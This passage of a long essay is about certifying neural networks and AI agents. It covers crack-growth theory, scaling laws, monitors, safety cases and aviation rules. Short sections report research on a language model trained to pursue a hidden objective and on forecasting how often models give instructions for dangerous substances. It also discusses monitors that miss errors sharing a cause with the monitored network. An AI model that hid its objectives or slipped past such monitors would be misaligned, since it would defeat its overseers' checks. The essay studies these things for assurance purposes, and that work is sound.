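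However, the method needs the right answer soon after each case. A lender waits months to find out whether a borrower repays, and when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the correction comes too late to prevent harm. Misses can also cluster, for example during the first snowfall. The method therefore suits frequent, mild errors. When errors are severe, it violates the argument's first premise, because it adjusts only after the harm has occurred. EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, and a system that adjusts its own target might count as one.

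Guarantees based on random sampling offer little protection against an opponent. Researchers have combined conformal prediction with randomized smoothing, so that the guarantee holds when a picture is altered by less than a stated amount. This helps against alterations too small to see, but the camouflage netting in the earlier example changes the picture by far more than such guarantees allow. The army can collect pictures of the netting and recalibrate, but the enemy can then change the netting.

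## What a scientific theory of deep learning could give a certifier

A proof covers one network and one property, and a statistical guarantee covers only cases like those in the data. A scientific theory could apply more widely if it let engineers predict, from a few measurements, when a given kind of system will fail. Aircraft engineers have such a theory for metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make small cracks grow until a part breaks.

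### How a theory of cracks led to inspection intervals

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and one broke up in flight in January 1954. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* recounts that the manufacturer then modified the fleet "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Those possibilities included fatigue in the wings but not in the fuselage, and a second Comet broke up in April.

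*Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how investigators found the cause. They put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The aircraft had been through 1,231 such cycles in service. After another 1,825 in the tank, the cabin burst during a check at a third above the normal load. A fatigue crack had started at the corner of an escape hatch.

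Engineers still needed to know how fast cracks grow. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and colleagues supplied a law:

growth per flight = C × (ΔK)ᵐ, where ΔK = Δσ × √(πa).

Here a is the size of the crack and Δσ is the change in stress during a flight. ΔK measures how strongly the load pulls at the crack's tip. C and m are constants that engineers measure for each alloy.

If m is 4, growth per flight is proportional to a². Suppose measurements put it at 10⁻⁵ × a² millimeters. A crack then grows from size a₀ to the size a₁ at which the part breaks in

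100,000 × (1/a₀ − 1/a₁) flights.

In 1969 an F-111 fighter-bomber lost a wing after only 107 flight hours because inspectors had missed a manufacturing flaw 23 millimeters long. From 1974, US Air Force rules made engineers assume that even new parts contain cracks. After an inspection in service, engineers must assume that a surface crack of 6.35 millimeters remains. If the part breaks when the crack reaches 25 millimeters, the crack takes about 11,750 flights to grow to that length. The rules require the part to survive two inspection periods, so inspectors must check it at least every 5,900 flights. If the stress is 20 percent higher than expected, the crack grows 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as fast, and inspectors must check the part more than twice as often.

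The theory gave engineers the relevant variables, a law connecting them, and the limits beyond which the law fails. According to Wanhill and colleagues, models of crack growth become unreliable for cracks much smaller than half a millimeter. In *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010) call analyses of when cracks first form "notoriously unreliable". They also report that in old aircraft, cracks of 0.5 to 1 millimeter ahead of a large one can reduce the remaining strength by 20 to 30 percent. US regulators have therefore required full-scale tests since 2011 to set a "limit of validity" for large transport aircraft.

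With a crack growth law and data on crack sizes, engineers can also estimate the probability of losing the aircraft on a single flight. The Air Force accepts a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ and considers anything above 10⁻⁵ unacceptable.

Fracture mechanics did not let engineers foresee every way a structure could fail. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost half its tailplane, although its designers had meant the structure to survive a crack. The crack had started where they did not expect one, under loads they had not foreseen. But where engineers did expect cracks, they could calculate a safety margin without modelling every atom. They tracked one quantity, the size of the crack, which grows before the structure fails, and they started from the largest crack an inspector might miss.

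### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of how networks learn is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and point to five lines of evidence.

1. *Solvable cases.* Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If every neuron passes on its sum unchanged, the equations show that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns early.
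2. *Useful limits.* Some equations become simpler when a network is infinitely wide, much as a gas is easier to describe than its molecules. Theorists can then calculate whether training will reshape the network's internal features or barely change them.
3. *Simple laws.* Some overall quantities, such as the loss on test data, follow short formulas.
4. *Settings that can be separated.* If developers scale a network in the right way, the best step size for a small version is nearly the best for a much wider one, so they can find it cheaply.
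5. *Universal behavior.* Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, though the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

One of the laws concerns the step size η from the training rule. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss looks like ½sw², where w is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness, or curvature. A training step changes w to

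w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w,

which brings it closer to the bottom only if s is less than 2/η. Above that value, every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. With a step size of 0.01, it settles near 200.

The best-known law predicts the loss from the amount of computation C used in training:

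L = a × C⁻ᵇ + c.

Developers find a, b and c by training small models. Suppose they get a = 2, b = 0.05 and c = 1, with C measured in multiples of the smallest run. The loss is 3.00 for the smallest run and 2.59 for a run 100 times larger, and the law predicts 2.26 for one 10,000 times larger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately in this way, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on programming problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

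Nobody can yet calculate b in advance from the data and the design of a realistic network. A certifier could still measure b and use the law, as aircraft engineers measure the constants in the laws they use.

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning matters for safety because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They say a theory would identify the variables and mechanisms to regulate, and could provide a firmer basis for research into the internal workings of networks. They also want the theory to state where it stops applying, as a limit of validity does for an aircraft.

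### Equal averages, different tails

According to Simon and colleagues, work in this field emphasizes "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". A certifier mostly needs to know about the rare cases with the worst errors.

A common measure of loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Suppose network A, which chooses between two answers, gives the right one a probability of 0.905 in every case. Its loss is always 0.1. Network B gives the right answer 0.914 in 999 cases out of 1,000, for a loss of 0.09, but only 0.00004 in the remaining case, for a loss of 10.1. B's average is

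0.999 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 10.1 ≈ 0.1.

A scaling law that predicted a loss of 0.1 would be correct for both networks, even though A never chooses the wrong answer and B does so once in 1,000 cases, assigning it almost all the probability each time. More training could lower B's loss on the ordinary cases to 0.07, and its average loss to 0.08, without correcting any of its errors.

Loss, computation and sharpness also describe a network as a whole, unlike the length of a crack, which an inspector can measure at a particular spot before anything breaks.

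### Forecasting rare behavior

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a quantity that does resemble it, called the elicitation probability. This is the probability that a query produces a particular harmful answer. Language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Testers can measure the elicitation probability, or calculate it from the model's word probabilities, before the model has ever given that answer.

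The more queries users send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that the worst query's elicitation probability p tends to follow a law in which log(−log p) falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the law it does so again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

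They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent over all test sizes. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts missed by far more.

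A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. This suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones. A certifier could add a margin by multiplying each of the tail method's forecasts by ten, which would have covered at least 72 percent of the cases it underestimated.

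The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones, and they don't account for attackers who adapt. They also depend on the model's randomness. A vision network with fixed weights gives the same output for a given picture every time, so it has no elicitation probability to estimate. Testers would need another measure, such as how close a wrong answer's score was to the top score.

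Testers can also measure a very small elicitation probability with importance sampling, a technique used to simulate rare accidents. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes making an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Suppose 10 percent of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate for the original is then 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful answers, while a thousand from the original would probably contain none. But the estimate misses any kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version never gives.

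*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model to make forecasts of its tail risk more accurate, rather than changing the forecasting method. Aircraft makers did something similar when they chose tougher alloys, in which damage is less likely to spread suddenly. A predictable model may still be unsafe, but a certifier could use the forecast to reject it.

### Predicting single tasks and unstable training

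Researchers train a separate model, called an assessor, to predict from test results whether a system will succeed at an individual task. A forecast of the worst query doesn't show this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an assessor that predicted language models' performance on more than 100 kinds of task better than the models' own confidence did. Assessors could help with agents, which are poor at recognizing their own failures. But an assessor learns from observed results, so it has little relevant data when failures are rare or conditions are new.

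Models can also be tested for fragility earlier, during training. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed the training of a simulated running robot by briefly raising the step size. Three standard learning methods had been performing about equally well before the disturbance. Performance then collapsed permanently with PPO, while SAC and TD3 kept learning. Similar performance can therefore hide differences in fragility during training, as it does after training among networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

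Zhang and colleagues looked back at completed runs and found that several internal measurements drifted together before collapses. They do not claim to forecast a collapse. The result is more useful to developers than to certifiers, because a developer would notice a collapsed model and not release it. To help a certifier, researchers would have to show that a disturbance that doesn't lower average performance still leaves measurable signs of a hidden defect.

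### Looking for failures inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features and calculations inside a trained network that produce its behavior. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI and Google used it to predict an error in an image classifier. They mapped the internal features that contributed to each answer and noticed that some of those for "great white shark" resembled a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white looks like a shark's mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a gray whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark.

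The approach can also reveal flaws in language models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's answers, so their success was only partly due to interpretability.

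These successes don't show how many failure modes remain. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgment. Researchers often assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a single direction in a network's internal activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Learning mechanics might show when such assumptions hold. If a search then found no failure modes, a certifier could treat that as evidence of their absence, much as an inspector can rule out cracks above a certain size.

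### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a program to develop mathematical guarantees for generative AI. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do, and when and why, "do not currently exist". The program covers three levels: specific problems, classes of problems, and the choice of a network design to suit a class. It has two 18-month phases and was due to start in January 2025, which would put its end in January 2028. Some teams develop theories and others test them. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test the theories on full-scale models, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

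For specific problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5 percent of the measured value. That is a demanding target for an average score but a weak one for safety. If a theory predicted a 99 percent success rate and the actual rate was 95 percent, the prediction would meet the target even though the system failed five times as often as predicted.

An early study funded by the program also focuses on averages. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on a whole test from its answers to a few questions, by comparing those answers with other models' answers to similar questions. On a collection of 18 tests and 93 models, with scores from 0 to 1, the best version of the method was off by 0.126 on average after one question per test, compared with 0.292 for scoring that question alone. After eight questions, the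 errors were 0.073 and 0.092. The method therefore reduces the number of questions needed to estimate a score.

### Is a tractable theory possible?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large trained network. Worden imagines a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, they show nothing about the other entries, because the only theory of the device is the table itself. People trust ordinary calculators because they can prove that the method works for every pair of numbers and then test whether the device follows it. Worden likens a network to the table because the network's theory would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to learn what it does with an input is to run it. Worden concludes that engineers must enclose the network in a guardrail simple enough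 to prove safe.

Taken literally, the argument rules out existing results, since verifiers have used the weights of small collision avoidance networks to show that the networks obey general rules. Tests also show more than Worden acknowledges. If the 120 multiplications were a random sample of those that users will request, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.5 percent on the error rate, whatever the table contains. But the tests can't show that a particular untested entry is correct, or that an opponent won't find a wrong one.

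Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning doesn't have to track every weight in a large network, which they agree is nearly hopeless. They see complexity as the obstacle rather than secrecy, since researchers can measure every weight and repeat every experiment. They answer critics who point to decades of failure by arguing that large, successful networks are recent and that major sciences took decades to develop. They concede that a full theory of language models is far off, but partial theories already help developers choose settings.

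Their comparison with gases works best for averages. Physicists can predict the pressure on a wall because the impacts of countless molecules average out, but missing a pedestrian is a single event whose effect does not average out. Fatigue is a better reply to Worden. A wing has far more atoms than any network has weights, and nobody could list them, yet engineers can calculate when a crack in it will become dangerous because many different cracks follow one law with a few measurable variables. Experiments will have to determine whether network failures also follow such a law. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues suggest that some harmful answers do, but nobody has yet found a law for the errors that a network processing camera images makes in conditions outside its training data.

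## Certifying the whole system around the network

Even without a law that predicts a network's errors, engineers can certify the system around it if they can limit the effects of those errors. For example, they can put a fence around a factory robot without knowing how its software works. They can't fence in an aircraft that is about to land, so they have to show that other parts of the system will detect the network's errors and respond in time. They can present their reasoning in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars.

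### A safety case for a runway aid

Valentin gives the example of a network that uses a camera picture to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and the angle at which it is pointing. Suppose a company builds a landing aid around such a network. The aid shows the runway's position on the pilot's display, and a separate program, the monitor, blanks the display when it detects an error. The dangerous failure is showing the pilot a wrong position without warning.

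The top claim is that at 20 listed runways, in daylight and good visibility, this failure happens on at most one approach in 100,000. Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network's position is wrong by more than 10 meters on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 recorded approaches with no such error |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of these errors | 300 errors that engineers caused by altering pictures, all detected |
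| When the display goes blank, the pilot lands by other means or climbs away | Simulator trials with pilots who did not expect the failure |
| The aid works only within its operating domain | Tests of the software that switches it off elsewhere |

The limits for the network and the monitor follow from the 3/n rule, and together they give

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Nobody had to explain how the network recognizes a runway. The company also needed only 3,300 trials, whereas testing the top claim directly would take 300,000 approaches without a failure.

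The saving depends on the monitor detecting the network's real errors as reliably as it detects the artificial ones. If it doesn't, the top claim can be false even though all the evidence in the table is correct.

### When one cause affects both

The exact formula for the system's failure rate is

P(network fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the network has failed).

The company measured the monitor's miss rate on altered pictures. It can use that figure in the formula only if the monitor's misses are independent of whatever makes the network fail in service. Suppose some of the network's failures happen in patches of thin fog, and the monitor, which examines the same camera picture, misses all of those but detects 99 percent of the others.

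| Share of the network's failures that happen in fog | System failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If fog causes half the failures, the monitor makes the system only twice as safe as the network alone, instead of 100 times.

The company could measure the miss rate on real failures, but at one failure in 1,000 approaches, it would need about 300,000 approaches to collect 300 failures, as many as the direct test would take. Dividing the system into parts therefore reduces testing only if engineers have some other reason to believe that the parts fail independently.

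The best reason to expect the network and its monitor to fail independently is that they work on different physical principles. A monitor that compares the network's answer with satellite navigation and a surveyed map doesn't depend on the camera, so fog can't affect it. Jamming can disable satellite navigation but leaves the camera picture intact. Engineers would still have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a clock error that makes both positions out of date. A second network trained on the same pictures would be a much weaker monitor.

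### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor can check a network's inputs, its confidence scores, or the state of the machine it controls. Input checks are meant to flag images unlike the training data, but Valentin shows that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores. "Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. If the training images include snow by day and dry runways at dusk, but no snow at dusk, the monitor's designers must decide whether that combination should trigger a warning even if the network handles it well. Confidence checks miss errors that the network makes with high confidence.

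Checking the machine's physical state is more dependable because engineers can write exact rules for it. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

Imagine an aircraft that taxis at 10 meters per second with a network steering it, and drifts sideways at 1 meter per second. The monitor and brakes take half a second to react, and the aircraft then needs 5 seconds to stop. It drifts 0.5 meters before the brakes act and 1 × 5 / 2 = 2.5 meters while they slow it down. If the position sensor can be wrong by 1 meter, the monitor must switch to the brakes when the wheels are still

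0.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 4 meters

from the edge of the pavement. The calculation needs the drift, the brakes and the sensor error, and nothing about the network.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main controller. In the taxiing example, it isn't because it can only stop the aircraft. If it could also steer the aircraft to its gate, the network would be unnecessary. The roadmap also asks whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly and how confident they can be in the backup. Those questions are harder to answer in flight, where an aircraft can't stop. A pilot who breaks off a landing needs working engines, enough fuel and clear airspace, so this fallback requires its own safety argument.

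False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If the runway monitor also blanks the display on 1 percent of good approaches, then in 100,000 approaches it detects 99 errors and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Airlines would soon want a less sensitive monitor, much as Uber delayed its test car's braking to avoid false alarms.

### Aviation's rules for learned systems

Aviation has the most developed rules for this kind of certification. Its engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where one would not affect safety. The European regulator, EASA, and the Swiss company Daedalean developed an approach called learning assurance. Its definition, quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), calls for planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have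 been identified and corrected". Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

Under EASA's objectives, a developer must:

- show that the data are accurate, correctly labeled and complete enough for the operating domain;
- set performance measures and test the network against them on independent data;
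- calculate a generalization bound, although EASA admits that these are often too loose for large models;
- identify the hardware and software used for training, and have them qualified if the safety argument relies on them;
- show that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer does not make it worse;
- explain the network's outputs in the detail that engineers and pilots each need.

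The developer has to record which data and training run produced each version of the network. This partly replaces the traceability that networks lack. An investigator can find out which pictures the network was trained on, but not which of them caused an error such as mistaking a taxiway for a runway.

EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labeled examples before entering service, and none at assurance levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that being part of a larger system doesn't lower a network's assurance level, so a developer can't rely on the surrounding system to make up for weak evidence about the network. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that conventional methods can support networks up to level C, including a network that reads runway signs, and a review that found no single method sufficient at every level. Their own Safety Nets work only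 where engineers have a table of correct answers.

None of this is final as of December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March. As of September, it had not published its responses, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's June draft guidance also covers operations with no person present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

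The joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that the committee had opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from the two standards bodies that month gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

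The FAA learns from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. In its roadmap, it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and gives learning AI low priority. The FAA recommends starting with low-risk uses and estimates that shared methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It concedes that a network's abnormal behavior "may not be identified, or even identifiable" in failure-mode analysis. It proposes extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

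Approvals so far are modest. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins deliberately chose a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects. The agreement covers the method of showing compliance but does not approve a product.

Daedalean sought approval at level C for a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. By June, regulators had completed two of four audits, and the expected date had moved to the end of 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). No approval appears to have been announced since. The pilots' association AOPA reported that Destinus would acquire Daedalean to use its technology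 in Destinus's uncrewed aircraft.

### The human supervisor

The altitude adviser and the traffic detector both leave the decision to a pilot, so the pilot is their fallback. EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and decades of experiments support that warning.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with instruments to watch. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to report those events responded to only 59 percent of them, although the instruments showed every one.

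Experts do better, but they still miss too many errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced group rated 82 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 46 percent correctly, and the least experienced group only 20 percent. Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference. A supervisor who caught 46 percent of the runway network's errors would reduce them from 1 in 1,000 approaches to about 1 in 1,850, still far more than the 1 in 100,000 in the safety case.

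Time also limits a person's ability to take over from an automated system. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers who had been watching the road took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds. The median rose to 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. At 30 meters per second, a car travels about 140 meters in 4.6 seconds and 780 meters in 26. People respond faster in emergencies, but the Uber car in Tempe detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

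Even drivers who keep their eyes on the road may fail to intervene when an automated car makes a mistake. In a study published in 2018 by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking at it. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, but many expected the car to act.

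Supervision can still help. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone was better. A supervisor therefore needs to be good at the task, and also needs enough time and a source of information other than the machine's output. The reviewers who approved the Minab strike had no such independent source.

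A landing pilot can have all three. On many instrument approaches, a pilot who can't see the runway or its lights at 60 meters above the ground must climb away. On a standard 3-degree descent at 70 meters per second, that point is about 16 seconds before touchdown. The rule works because the pilot looks for the runway itself and doesn't have to judge whether the instrument guidance is right.

### Can the method extend to language-model agents?

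The runway aid has one task and covers 20 runways, whereas a language-model agent may receive any request and act through any website or tool. In their May 2026 proposal, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that safe agents need three separately certified layers of checks. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on the residents of Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring them water if needed.

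1. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether the present conditions are ones in which the robot is certified to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure there, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
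3. The functional layer checks movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees, with a probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check isn't enough, because when the plan is written nobody knows whether Room 15 will be free or who will step into the corridor. This is a good argument for checking at three different times but a weaker one for having three separate components. One program could run all the checks, though its parts would be harder to certify separately.

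The arithmetic differs from that of the runway monitor. A monitor is a backup, so the system fails only if both parts fail. The three layers guard against different dangers, and the system is safe only if all of them work. If each keeps its guarantee on 99.9 percent of tasks, the worst case for the system is

0.999 + 0.999 + 0.999 − 2 = 0.997,

or three failures in 1,000 tasks. This limit needs no assumption of independence, but the system may be less reliable than any single layer.

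Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter limit, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As stated, that formula is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose the layers share a language model whose errors make all three fail on the same 1 task in 1,000, and they never fail otherwise. Each of the three pairs then fails together with probability 0.001, so the formula gives a safety probability of 0.997 + 0.003 = 1, even though the system fails once in 1,000 tasks.

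Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent trials. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that every model update requires new estimates and that nobody has a good measure of how far an agent's plan departs from an acceptable one. The proposal also excludes groups of agents, which can mislead one another through their messages.

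The operational layer poses a deeper difficulty because it needs a list of certified conditions. Such a list is possible for a care home but not for the open internet. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, this layer would have had to determine whether a target was real, which the models got wrong.

The method can work for agents if developers first limit what they can do. An agent restricted to 50 refunds a day, of at most $100 each, can't lose more than $5,000 a day through refunds, whatever its model does. Ordinary software can enforce those limits, just as a safety controller limits a robot's force. But no such cap exists for the harm from a wrong medical answer, and every restriction removes some of the flexibility that makes a general agent useful.

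### The danger of arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to show that a system is safe will collect supporting tests and may not look hard for conditions, such as fog, in which the system fails. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

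The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The review also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. It recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

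One remedy is eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers include in the argument the reasons each claim might be false, then try to rule them out. For the runway monitor, these would include fog, a dirty lens and new runway markings. The method makes it harder to overlook a known doubt, but it can't count doubts that nobody has thought of.

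Independent assessors can raise doubts the developer missed, provided the developer can't pick lenient ones. A single confidence score for the whole argument is less useful. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed ways to calculate one and found that each could give implausible results.

Another remedy is to decide before a system enters service which observations would prove the safety case wrong. The runway network should average at most 10 large errors per 10,000 approaches. A network that only just met this limit would have less than a one in 200 chance of making 20 or more in its first 10,000 approaches. If the runway network makes that many, the company should withdraw the aid and find out why.

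The company must also compare recordings with satellite positions for approaches on which the monitor raised no alarm. Otherwise it will count only the errors the monitor detected and never learn about the fog.
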